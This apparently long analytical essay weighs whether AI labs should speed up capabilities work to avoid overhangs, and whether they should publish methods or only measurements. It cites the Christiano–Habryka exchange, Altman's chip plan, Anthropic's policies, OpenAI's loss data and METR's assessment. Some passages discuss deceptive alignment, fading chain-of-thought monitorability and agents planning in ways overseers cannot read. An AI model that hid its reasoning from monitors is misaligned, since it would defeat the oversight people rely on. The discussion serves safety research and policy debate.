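Six months earlier, Christiano (2023) had used similar reasoning in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* to defend his own work. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Some safety researchers complained that it made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer.

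Christiano answered that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that avoiding it would "at best" have created an overhang. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and change would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. By the same logic, he would rather have the first transformative AI come from a $10 billion training run than from a $1 billion one, presumably because few developers could then quickly pay for a run ten times as large. He expected such effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

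Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this was far too low. He argued that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and earlier models, and that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT made such an impression because it was easy to use and because people hadn't realized how good language models already were. He thought they would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

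Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of it. Both thought the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI closer. Christiano estimated by 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka estimated by 8 to 16 weeks, which is four to eight times as much.

Habryka was even more worried that ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race, which he expected to make regulation harder. The formula r·v − 1 doesn't include this effect. Slower progress later may make up for some of the lost time, but it doesn't remove the new competitors.

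### Support from other researchers

Few people had written down the argument for closing overhangs early. In the discussion of Conjecture's post, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, could think of only a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment Shah had written himself, and a short post by the researcher Kaj Sotala. Shah agreed that having less time for alignment research was bad, but thought critics were ignoring a real benefit.

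ARC Evals staff were, on average, sympathetic to Christiano's arguments but less confident in them than he was. One commenter was much less sure than Christiano that faster progress on agents was harmless, but agreed that understanding capabilities was valuable and thought this alone justified a good deal of sharing.

In 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy also surveyed safety researchers on whether funding research on the capabilities of language models would do more good than harm. Among eight people whose answers it published by name, two said the effect would be positive, five, including Habryka, leaned positive, and one had no idea. The eight had agreed to have their answers published, so they may not be typical. They were also judging a programme to measure capabilities, so their answers are little evidence of support for publishing training methods.

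Others defended language agents rather than measurement. In 2023, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that these agents were a particularly safe route to AGI. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, combined this idea with OpenAI's argument about compute. He feared that if people slowed down language models, the models would be overtaken by agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful actions. He thought developers would find language-model agents easier to control because they at least summarize their reasoning in ordinary words. One reader called this a false choice, because companies would build agents out of language models and every improvement in the models would make the agents more capable.

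### Whether agents would stay readable

Christiano was also willing to tolerate faster progress on agents because he thought people could understand what the agents were doing. An agent like Auto-GPT breaks a task into steps that a person could read and judge. By arranging those steps better, developers can reach a given level of capability with a weaker language model. Christiano thought this reduced the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while secretly pursuing other goals. He expected that risk to grow with the complexity of whatever developers train as a single unit.

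Habryka doubted that agents would stay this way. He expected developers to train them end to end, which means letting an agent attempt whole tasks in complicated environments and adjusting the model based on the results. The agent could then learn to plan inside the model, where nobody can read its plans. He thought this was among the worst ways to build agents if people wanted to align them. He also knew of no fair example in which splitting a task among several copies of a model worked better than a good prompt. Another reader offered Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well and whose designers had shown that its separate parts mattered. Habryka agreed that it was a good example.

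In reply, Christiano made testable predictions. He expected a growing performance gap between models that answer at once, those that reason in writing and those that also use tools. He thought end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than that of RLHF. He predicted that even models trained this way would still use steps that at least looked understandable to people. He wanted developers to reward an agent when an overseer approved of its proposed action, regardless of the action's results. This would give the agent less reason to find harmful ways of getting good results.

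Habryka was right about the training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to produce its reasoning model o1-preview, and other developers soon trained similar models, often by rewarding correct final answers. The gains were substantial. But Christiano was right that reasoning in writing and using tools would become more valuable and, at first, that people would still be able to follow the reasoning.

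Safety researchers soon tried to make use of this. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called it a unique opportunity to check AI systems for an intent to misbehave. They warned that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

The argument also continued under Christiano's post, where one reader believed that experiments had largely refuted Habryka's prediction that hidden reasoning would take over, because language models had proved bad at combining several facts without writing anything down. Habryka answered that models could solve most problems without visible steps and needed them only for the hardest. He also pointed to strange passages in the written reasoning of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

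By the end of 2026, the evidence favoured Habryka's view more than it had before. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests leading models before their release, considers an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. The institute's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI's Pachocki had described the same trend in September.

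This matters for Christiano's first argument because his estimates of r and v alone implied no net benefit or harm. The safety advantage of readable agents was his main reason for guessing that better agent design was good overall. As that advantage shrinks, the estimated net benefit falls towards zero, or below zero if agent design is no longer neglected. The second argument doesn't depend on readable agents. Habryka rejected Christiano's view of them in 2023 but still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good on balance.

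The outcome also makes it harder to say which methods are safe to publish. One reader of *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* had concluded that researchers should keep quiet about how to train base models, which come out of the first stage of training on large amounts of text, but could share test results, prompts, agent software and "posttraining" techniques that don't add to a model's hidden reasoning. The reinforcement learning behind the new reasoning models is a post-training technique, so a researcher following this rule in 2023 would have had to predict whether such training would keep a model's reasoning visible or help to hide it.

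## The case against: a rationalization for acceleration

Critics suspect that people who gain from moving fast have found a safety reason for what they would have done anyway. Altman runs a company that makes money from stronger models, and Christiano helped develop a training method that he later defended with an overhang argument. Some critics also argue for keeping capability insights secret, for reasons that don't depend on the other side's motives.

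### The oil company that promises to stop later

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) compares Altman's essay to an imaginary statement by ExxonMobil. In the statement, the company promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, and it keeps pumping oil in the meantime. An environmentalist might welcome the promise but doubt that a single obvious moment of danger will ever come, or that an oil company would admit it had come.

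Alexander knew that the comparison with global warming was imperfect, because every bit of warming does harm, whereas GPT-3 hurt nobody. But he thought that harmless chatbots still "burn timeline", because building them brings dangerous systems closer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031, which cut the time left for alignment research from twenty years to eight. He suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, but if they were right, researchers had lost twelve years. Acceleration would have to make up for a loss of about that size, for example by adding three years near the end that are each worth four early ones.

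He also found OpenAI's pace hard to reconcile with its wish for gradual change. A company that wanted society to adapt step by step would release a model, then wait until people had adjusted and safety researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

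Alexander hadn't asked OpenAI for its reasons, so he tried to supply better ones. One resembled Christiano's argument about neglected methods. If researchers leave easy improvements to algorithms unfound, an AI somewhat smarter than people might find them and become far smarter before anyone noticed. Getting smarter by using bigger computers would be harder to hide. Another reason was about racing. If the most careful laboratory is two years ahead, it could slow down now and give researchers two more years to study chatbots, or keep its lead and slow down just before AI becomes dangerous, when two years of research would be more useful.

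He doubted this would work. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and competitors had matched OpenAI's language and image models within months. Safety researchers told him existing systems already gave them as much work as they could handle. One said the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on. Such plans also require companies to race now and become cautious later, when their lead is worth the most money. OpenAI's motives matter because Altman was asking readers to trust its future conduct, and a company's incentives are evidence of how it will act.

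Readers of Altman's essay raised the same suspicion in online forums. One thought the point about coordination was "not completely crazy" and had once taken it seriously when it came from somebody who didn't run an AI company. But this reader thought ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made coordination worse, and wouldn't have been surprised if Altman had come up with his reasons afterwards. Another pointed out that OpenAI had written about postponing GPT-4 to reduce acceleration. A delay costs a company money, so this is some evidence against the simplest version of the charge, although it also fits poorly with believing that short timelines are safer.

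### Bias without a salary

Motives other than money may also bias people. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) described people who feared AI but still dismissed the idea of slowing it down. Some hoped that advanced AI would come early enough to save their lives. Others disliked being on the side of the Luddites, wanted to take part in a fascinating scientific project or felt uncomfortable about obstructing other people's work.

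Grace had heard several versions of the overhang argument and thought they were plausible but could easily be wrong. She knew of no decisive analysis. Her main complaint was that people relied on these arguments too readily. She argued that slowing down a dangerous technology seems sensible on most views of the world, while racing ahead is good only if a specific theory is right, and terrible if it is wrong. The less thought someone has given to such a theory, the less they should rely on it.

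Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that restraint is risky as well as publication, because an attempt to limit public understanding of AI "could easily have catastrophic consequences". This is a good argument for publishing test results but a less persuasive one for publishing training methods, because outsiders can learn what a model does without knowing how to build one.

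He also answered the suspicion about his motives. He admitted that it might look odd for so many arguments to point towards sharing, but said he had supported the ARC Evals project because he already thought such work did much more good than harm, so his belief was not "a post hoc rationalization". Nobody else can check whether the belief came first. His defence of RLHF is easier to suspect, because he published it years after doing the work.

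### Altman's chip plan

Although nobody can observe Altman's motives, anyone can compare his decisions with the reasons he gives. The comparison is informative only where fear of an overhang and commercial interest would lead to different decisions. Someone who fears a compute overhang should oppose a faster build-out of chips, publish evaluations more readily than methods, and say when the acceleration should stop.

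In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Altman wanted to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion to increase AI chip production. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers would build the factories together, and the sum was far larger than the existing semiconductor industry. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that, by the reasoning Altman had published a year earlier, more compute would make the arrival of AGI more dangerous.

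Suppose a laboratory's stock of chips doubles every two years and AGI arrives in five. By then the stock will be 5.7 times as large as today. If new factories make it double every year instead, it will be 32 times as large, and the laboratory can run nearly six times as many copies of its new system on the first day. The extra chips might also make AGI arrive in three years instead of five. The stock would then be eight times as large as today, still more than in the first case, and everyone would have two fewer years to prepare.

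One forum reader defended the plan as a way to make a slow takeoff more likely, arguing that if investors will eventually spend trillions on AI hardware, spending the money early leaves less for a sudden burst later. Another reader thought developers would discover safety problems as they scaled up, before the hardware could support a superintelligence. The first defence works better for money than for factory capacity, because a late burst of investment couldn't quickly produce chips unless the factories already existed.

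Whether the chips would sit idle also matters. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) said the industry had gone from a surplus of compute to a shortage by the second quarter of 2026. But OpenAI quickly reassigned processors in August 2026, which suggests that a sudden jump is still possible during a shortage.

Daniel (2024) reported in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* that Altman told critics they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substack posts about why it would fail. This retort does not address the overhang.

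The reported plan is the best evidence that Altman's compute argument was a rationalization. He may have changed his mind about compute or thought the benefits of plentiful chips outweighed the danger. In either case, fear of a compute overhang did not guide his largest decision about compute. But Altman also defended early AGI on grounds of coordination, and gradual releases on grounds of learning, so one critic went too far in concluding that the plan invalidated OpenAI's entire justification for its strategy.

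Christiano passes this test, since he thought compute was one of the worst things to accelerate. But he ran a nonprofit that did not depend on selling AI, so he had much less to lose by holding that opinion than Altman would have had.

### Evaluations and a stopping point

OpenAI published many test results for GPT-4 while keeping its methods to itself. This seems to be to its credit but tells us little about its sincerity, because any company has commercial reasons to advertise good scores and hide how it got them. Cases where a company would rather say nothing are more informative, such as OpenAI's long silence about its 2023 progress on reasoning models. Christiano does better here, because he wanted testers to publish their agents' failures too.

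Neither gave a precise stopping point in advance. Alexander wanted OpenAI to make a commitment like an oil company signing a legally binding promise to change course if warming passed 1.5 degrees. OpenAI's charter came closest. It promised that if a careful project was close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Alexander asked who would estimate that chance and who would decide which projects were careful. Altman and Brockman's 2026 plan had a similar gap because it didn't specify its first limit.

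Laboratories may still slow down without a precise rule. On 19 August 2026, Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading developers seemed "sort of paused", like racing drivers under a yellow flag, though he was unsure whether this was more than a short break. Christiano did give a rough date when acceleration stopped being good, around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, but he gave it in 2023, too late for it to restrain anyone.

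### The case for keeping insights secret

The positive case for secrecy doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues set it out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023).

Critics worried first about the number of groups that can build dangerous systems. Publishing a method helps both careful and careless developers, and one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each group independently had a 10 percent chance of deploying something disastrous, the chance that at least one would do so would be 27 percent with three groups, 65 percent with ten and 88 percent with twenty.

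They also thought publications and launches attract competitors. GPT-3's release probably helped others build similar models sooner by creating publicity, revealing useful ideas and encouraging open-source tools. They thought DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper might have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models. The paper gave scaling laws for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. A developer who had divided it badly could use these laws to get a better model from the same chips. Publishing them therefore reduced a method overhang, but it may also have intensified the race.

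Finally, secrecy may protect a lead that a careful laboratory can use to work on safety. If its nearest rival is twelve months behind, the laboratory can pause for almost a year and remain first. If publishing its methods lets the rival catch up in three months, the laboratory loses nine months of possible safety work. Wasil and colleagues imagined twenty laboratories within three months of one another. In that situation, even the cautious ones would feel pressure to cut corners, which would increase the pressure on everyone else.

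People often defend racing on the grounds that a rival will build the technology anyway. Grace tested this with a game between two players, each of whom chooses whether to build. A player gives up one unit to build, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anybody builds, there is a chance p of a catastrophe in which both lose ten units and neither takes anything from the other. A player who builds alone can expect 9 − 20p, compared with 0 if neither builds. If the other player is building, joining in gives −1 − 10p and holding back gives −10. When p is below 45 percent, each player should build whatever the other does. Above 90 percent, neither should ever build. Between those values, each should do what the other does. Grace set p at 50 percent and stressed that her numbers were invented.

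In that middle range, the outcome depends on what players believe about each other. A laboratory that publishes a new method may convince its rivals that it is racing, and they will then race too. But secrecy won't necessarily calm them, because they may assume the worst about a competitor whose work they can't see.

Another argument for secrecy is that a laboratory can't reverse publication, but it can still publish a withheld paper later. This is a good reason to wait when the effects are unclear. It is weaker if the overhang argument is right, because delay then does harm that later publication can't undo.

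Researchers build careers on publications, so they need some reward for keeping quiet. Wasil and colleagues suggested storing time-stamped findings in private repositories. Grace imagined a journal that would verify a result, announce that it existed and record who found it first, without revealing the details. She took the idea from the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues, who kept nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s. Some physicists sent papers to journals to establish that they were first and asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely.

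Secrecy has drawbacks, which Wasil and colleagues acknowledged. It can keep outside safety researchers from finding flaws, and it delays the benefits of AI. They expected secrecy to have only a small effect on when AGI arrives. If they were right, it mostly changes who reaches AGI and how many compete to build it.

It is also unclear whether a lead would last. Alexander's examples of competitors catching up within months suggest it wouldn't. But OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a detailed paper, so the examples don't show how quickly competitors would have caught up if OpenAI had stayed silent.

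The larger difficulty is that this part of the case for secrecy assumes the leading developers are relatively responsible. Wasil and colleagues conceded this, and also that concentrating power in a few firms could otherwise be bad. Anyone who thinks that AI companies rationalize whatever benefits them has little reason to expect those companies to use a lead to improve safety. A critic therefore can't easily accuse a laboratory of rationalization and also use this argument against it.

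### Anthropic's policy and its fate

By 2023 several leading developers were moving away from openness. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested that year that the industry's habit of publishing its findings might have to end. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish research that made AI more capable, because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating advanced capabilities. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed.

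Anthropic nevertheless accepted part of the case for building early. It thought that some serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. So it wanted to build strong models without teaching others to do the same. But this made Anthropic another developer at the frontier, which is a drawback according to the argument for having fewer actors.

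Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 provides little evidence about overhangs, because the delay was short. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so the public waited well under a year for a comparable chatbot.

In his note *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak found the company's statement unpersuasive because it never discussed incentives. He expected enormous pressure on its founders, funders and employees to accelerate, and wanted to know why they would resist it. His worry about releases proved justified. In 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the best existing models. Some supporters felt misled because they had understood that the company would not push the frontier. An employee replied that they had never had that impression, even before joining.

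Anthropic had also adopted a "responsible scaling policy". Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, described it as a pledge to stop building models whose capabilities had outgrown the company's ability to control them. Anthropic later loosened the pledge to compete with other developers.

The policy on publishing lasted longer, and the 2023 statement was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026. By then the company had become a leading seller of AI, so keeping its methods secret also protected its business. Anthropic kept the kind of restraint that hurt its business least, which makes that restraint poor evidence of sincerity.

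### Suspicion about slowing down

In September 2026, after Amodei called for pacing (deliberately limiting how fast the strongest AI improves), critics applied the argument from motive to him. The business analyst Ben Thompson, in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), believed that concern about safety motivated the proposal, but thought a slowdown would also solve several problems for the leading laboratories, whose models were improving so quickly that overhangs had formed around them.

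Thompson argues that fast progress creates overhangs and slower progress reduces them, which sounds like the reverse of Altman's claim in 2023. Both can be right, because Altman meant compute that a future AI could use at once, whereas Thompson was mainly interested in how the AI business adapts to models that change every few months.

Slower progress might not help the laboratories' business. Thompson had expected the laboratories to earn high profits by tying their models closely to the software that runs them as agents. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told him that Microsoft would use its own software and rotate models from several developers through it. If the best models stop improving for a while, cheaper ones may catch up, and a customer like Microsoft can switch to them.

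Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also accepted that Amodei was sincere, but thought that all of Amodei's proposals benefited Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to go public. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, thought commercial reasons mattered more than technical ones, and suggested that spending billions on a race for the biggest model might not be the best sales pitch.

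Karpf's most useful objection concerns Amodei's proposal that outside evaluators work inside each laboratory, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective because governments require banks to admit them. He expected evaluators without that backing either to be outmatched by better-paid colleagues or to apply for jobs at the company they were checking. This objection does not depend on Amodei's character or financial interests.

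Critics have used commercial interest to explain both why companies wanted to speed up in 2023 and why they wanted to slow down in 2026. Because this explanation fits both recommendations, it doesn't help determine which is correct. But it can affect how much weight to give a claim that nobody can check. Altman profits from an early start, so readers have more reason to doubt him if he only asserts that it will reduce the overhang than if he publishes a calculation they can examine.

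### What remains without the motives

The remaining objection is that supporters of the overhang argument bear the burden of proof. The argument weighs an indirect benefit against a direct harm, and one forum critic argued that people should presume the harm is larger until someone has estimated both for a specific proposal.

The same critic thought the compute argument had become almost indefensible because AI progress had greatly accelerated chip manufacturing. Demand from data centres had also led companies to build and restart nuclear power plants. Starting early may therefore increase the overhang it is supposed to reduce.

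Another reader defended a narrower version of the argument. Governments might pause AI only after it has caused mass unemployment, when it is already close to automating AI research. If they limited training compute but let research on algorithms continue, a small improvement in efficiency might be enough to make the limit ineffective. A sceptic replied that four conditions would all have to hold: unemployment triggers the pause, AI is by then very close to automating research, the pause lasts long enough for chips to accumulate, and it ends before safety research has made much progress. If each condition had a 50 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be about 6 percent. The first reader thought the first two conditions were quite likely but was much less confident about the other two.

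Even if all four held, they would mainly be a reason to design a pause carefully, for example by limiting chip production and research on algorithms as well as training runs. They would not show that a laboratory should publish a training method today. To justify publishing, its researchers would have to estimate how long rivals would otherwise take to find the method, how much more compute those rivals would have by then, and how many careless developers could use the method immediately.

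## The middle position: publish measurements, withhold methods

A laboratory could avoid most of those estimates by publishing how capable its systems are and how fast they improve, while withholding how it builds them, because a careless developer can't use a test score to train a model. People who hold this middle position can accept much of the critics' case for keeping methods secret, but they think secrecy about progress creates a sudden jump of its own.

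### Progress the public can't see

Suppose a laboratory's best model improves by one unit a month and the laboratory tells nobody for a year. Its staff see steady progress, while everyone else sees a sudden jump of twelve units. There was no compute overhang or method overhang, because no chips stood idle and no method went unused. Governments, employers and outside safety researchers still have to adjust to a year of progress at once. The laboratory could have warned them by publishing monthly scores, without revealing its method.

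Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in 2025 against training AGI in secret. He thought secrecy made it more likely that developers would lose control of AI and that a few people would use it to gain too much power. He wanted AI companies to publish their most important internal metrics and let employees talk about how the companies use their own models. He also wanted at least ten thousand outside researchers to have closely monitored access to models that companies were still using only internally.

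Kokotajlo once believed that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he expected them to race about as hard as they could anyway, and the Chinese government to find out what was happening even if the American public didn't. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

One reader replied that American companies probably don't spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. This reader thought Kokotajlo's measures would speed up competitors a lot by pointing them in the right research direction, helping them raise money and letting them train on the model's output. Another reader answered that these are good reasons for a company not to disclose on its own, but that the important question is what would happen if every company had to. This second reader thought investors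 and people in the industry already know roughly what is going on, while the public can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it.

The first reader had some sympathy for that answer but saw complications. It might be best for information to flow only from reckless companies to careful ones, which isn't possible under a rule that applies to everyone. The reader also estimated a 2 to 20 percent chance that public pressure would make companies' spending on safety worse.

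These objections apply much more to some of Kokotajlo's proposals than to others. A rival can't train a model on a competitor's test scores, and scores are less likely to reveal a technique than employees who talk about their work. The remaining worries about published metrics are that they could guide rivals' research and attract investment.

Even specialists can be surprised by progress they can't see. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was already speeding up AI research much more than he had realised or expected, if he took METR's new assessment of Anthropic at face value. He had followed the subject closely for years, so legislators were probably further behind. But a published number may not be enough to make them pay attention. In Altman's experience, people ignored AGI until they could use ChatGPT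 themselves.

### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 22, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. Developers rarely release such data.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the score. Testers give the model a text, look up the probability it assigned to each actual next token, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 10 percent would score 2.30.

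OpenAI used a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The table lists scores from OpenAI's post, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and converts each into the probability the model typically gave the correct token.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
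| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These small differences in score compound over longer texts. A model that scores 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that a model scoring 0.91 does.

Pachocki considers this measure important because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that most other techniques harness that intelligence. He hoped developers would use log-perplexity to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing the scores "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to outweigh this.

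Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR's other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

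At the old rate, it would take almost seven years to get from GPT-4's score to 0.76. At the new rate, it would take just under a year, and getting from there to 0.70 would take less than five more months. The new rate comes from only a few models over several months, so it may not last. But a government can plan for the possibility that it will, which would be hard if it had seen only the finished products.

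In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) thought that public information already explained most of the break. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and Brockman had then described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research producing results at the same time. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the research it had saved up and then used spare compute for a few larger runs. gw wasn't certain of this but considered it the leading explanation. If it is right, two years of fairly ordinary research appeared to the public as a sudden break in the trend.

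### How far to trust the curve

How OpenAI measured the loss may explain some of the sevenfold difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o in 2024, and its scores may not correct for the change. If the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 900, a model that predicts the whole file equally well would have a loss of 1.0 per token instead of 0.9. An uncorrected change would therefore hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That would make the early trend look too flat and the later acceleration too large, but it couldn't have caused the loss to fall in 2026.

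OpenAI also admits that it had little held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thought possible but doubtful. Ord also pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general progress. Vladimir Ivanov examined this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. He measured their base models' perplexity on web text, code and a mixture of other data, and the choice of data made little difference to his results. This is some reassurance about OpenAI's test, although OpenAI's models may differ from the ones he studied.

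A more serious problem is that the measure leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In that time OpenAI developed its reasoning models, which became far more capable. Someone who tracked only this measure in 2024 would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

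Ivanov used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, to estimate how much progress the measure misses. Among the models he studied, the index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed log-perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. So about 52 percent of the progress would have happened even if perplexity had stayed the same, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent.

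The measure can also overstate progress. Techkoll reported that METR found no break in early 2026 in either the Epoch index or its own capability index. Three METR researchers suggested, as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning, to solve problems. They said OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in that respect at some times and mainly in raw prediction at others.

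These results make it hard to use the loss curve to measure how fast AI is progressing. The curve is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026, but weak evidence that its models became useful seven times as fast. Laboratories that want to inform the public would have to publish both loss and benchmark results.

Mowshowitz had urged Anthropic to publish its own scores, and on December 4 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, did so. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said he was "responding in kind". METR thought Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. The companies used different data, so the two curves don't show which company is ahead. Anthropic responded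 to OpenAI's disclosure in only twelve days, which supports the idea that a company can change what its competitors publish by going first.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had published a different kind of measurement on November 5. It spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

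METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

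*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also looked for the cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

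This is the middle position in practice, since outsiders got a rate of progress and rivals didn't get the details behind it. The drawback is that outsiders can't easily test the explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

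If so, the doubling was mostly a one-time gain, and there is less reason to expect AI to keep accelerating its own development. METR partly agreed, since it thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Full publication would have let other researchers try to settle the matter, though they might not have succeeded, because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

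A company can also mislead people with a summary that is technically true. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

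The wording mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. A published estimate with its range of uncertainty would have let readers see how close the company was to the threshold.

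The redactions may also not all have been necessary. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, strongly suspected that the unredacted assessment contained Anthropic's perplexity scores, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic withheld in early November a kind of data that it chose to publish a month later, after OpenAI had done so. That would suggest the data wasn't very dangerous, unless OpenAI's disclosure had already done most of the harm.

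### What a rival learns from a bare number

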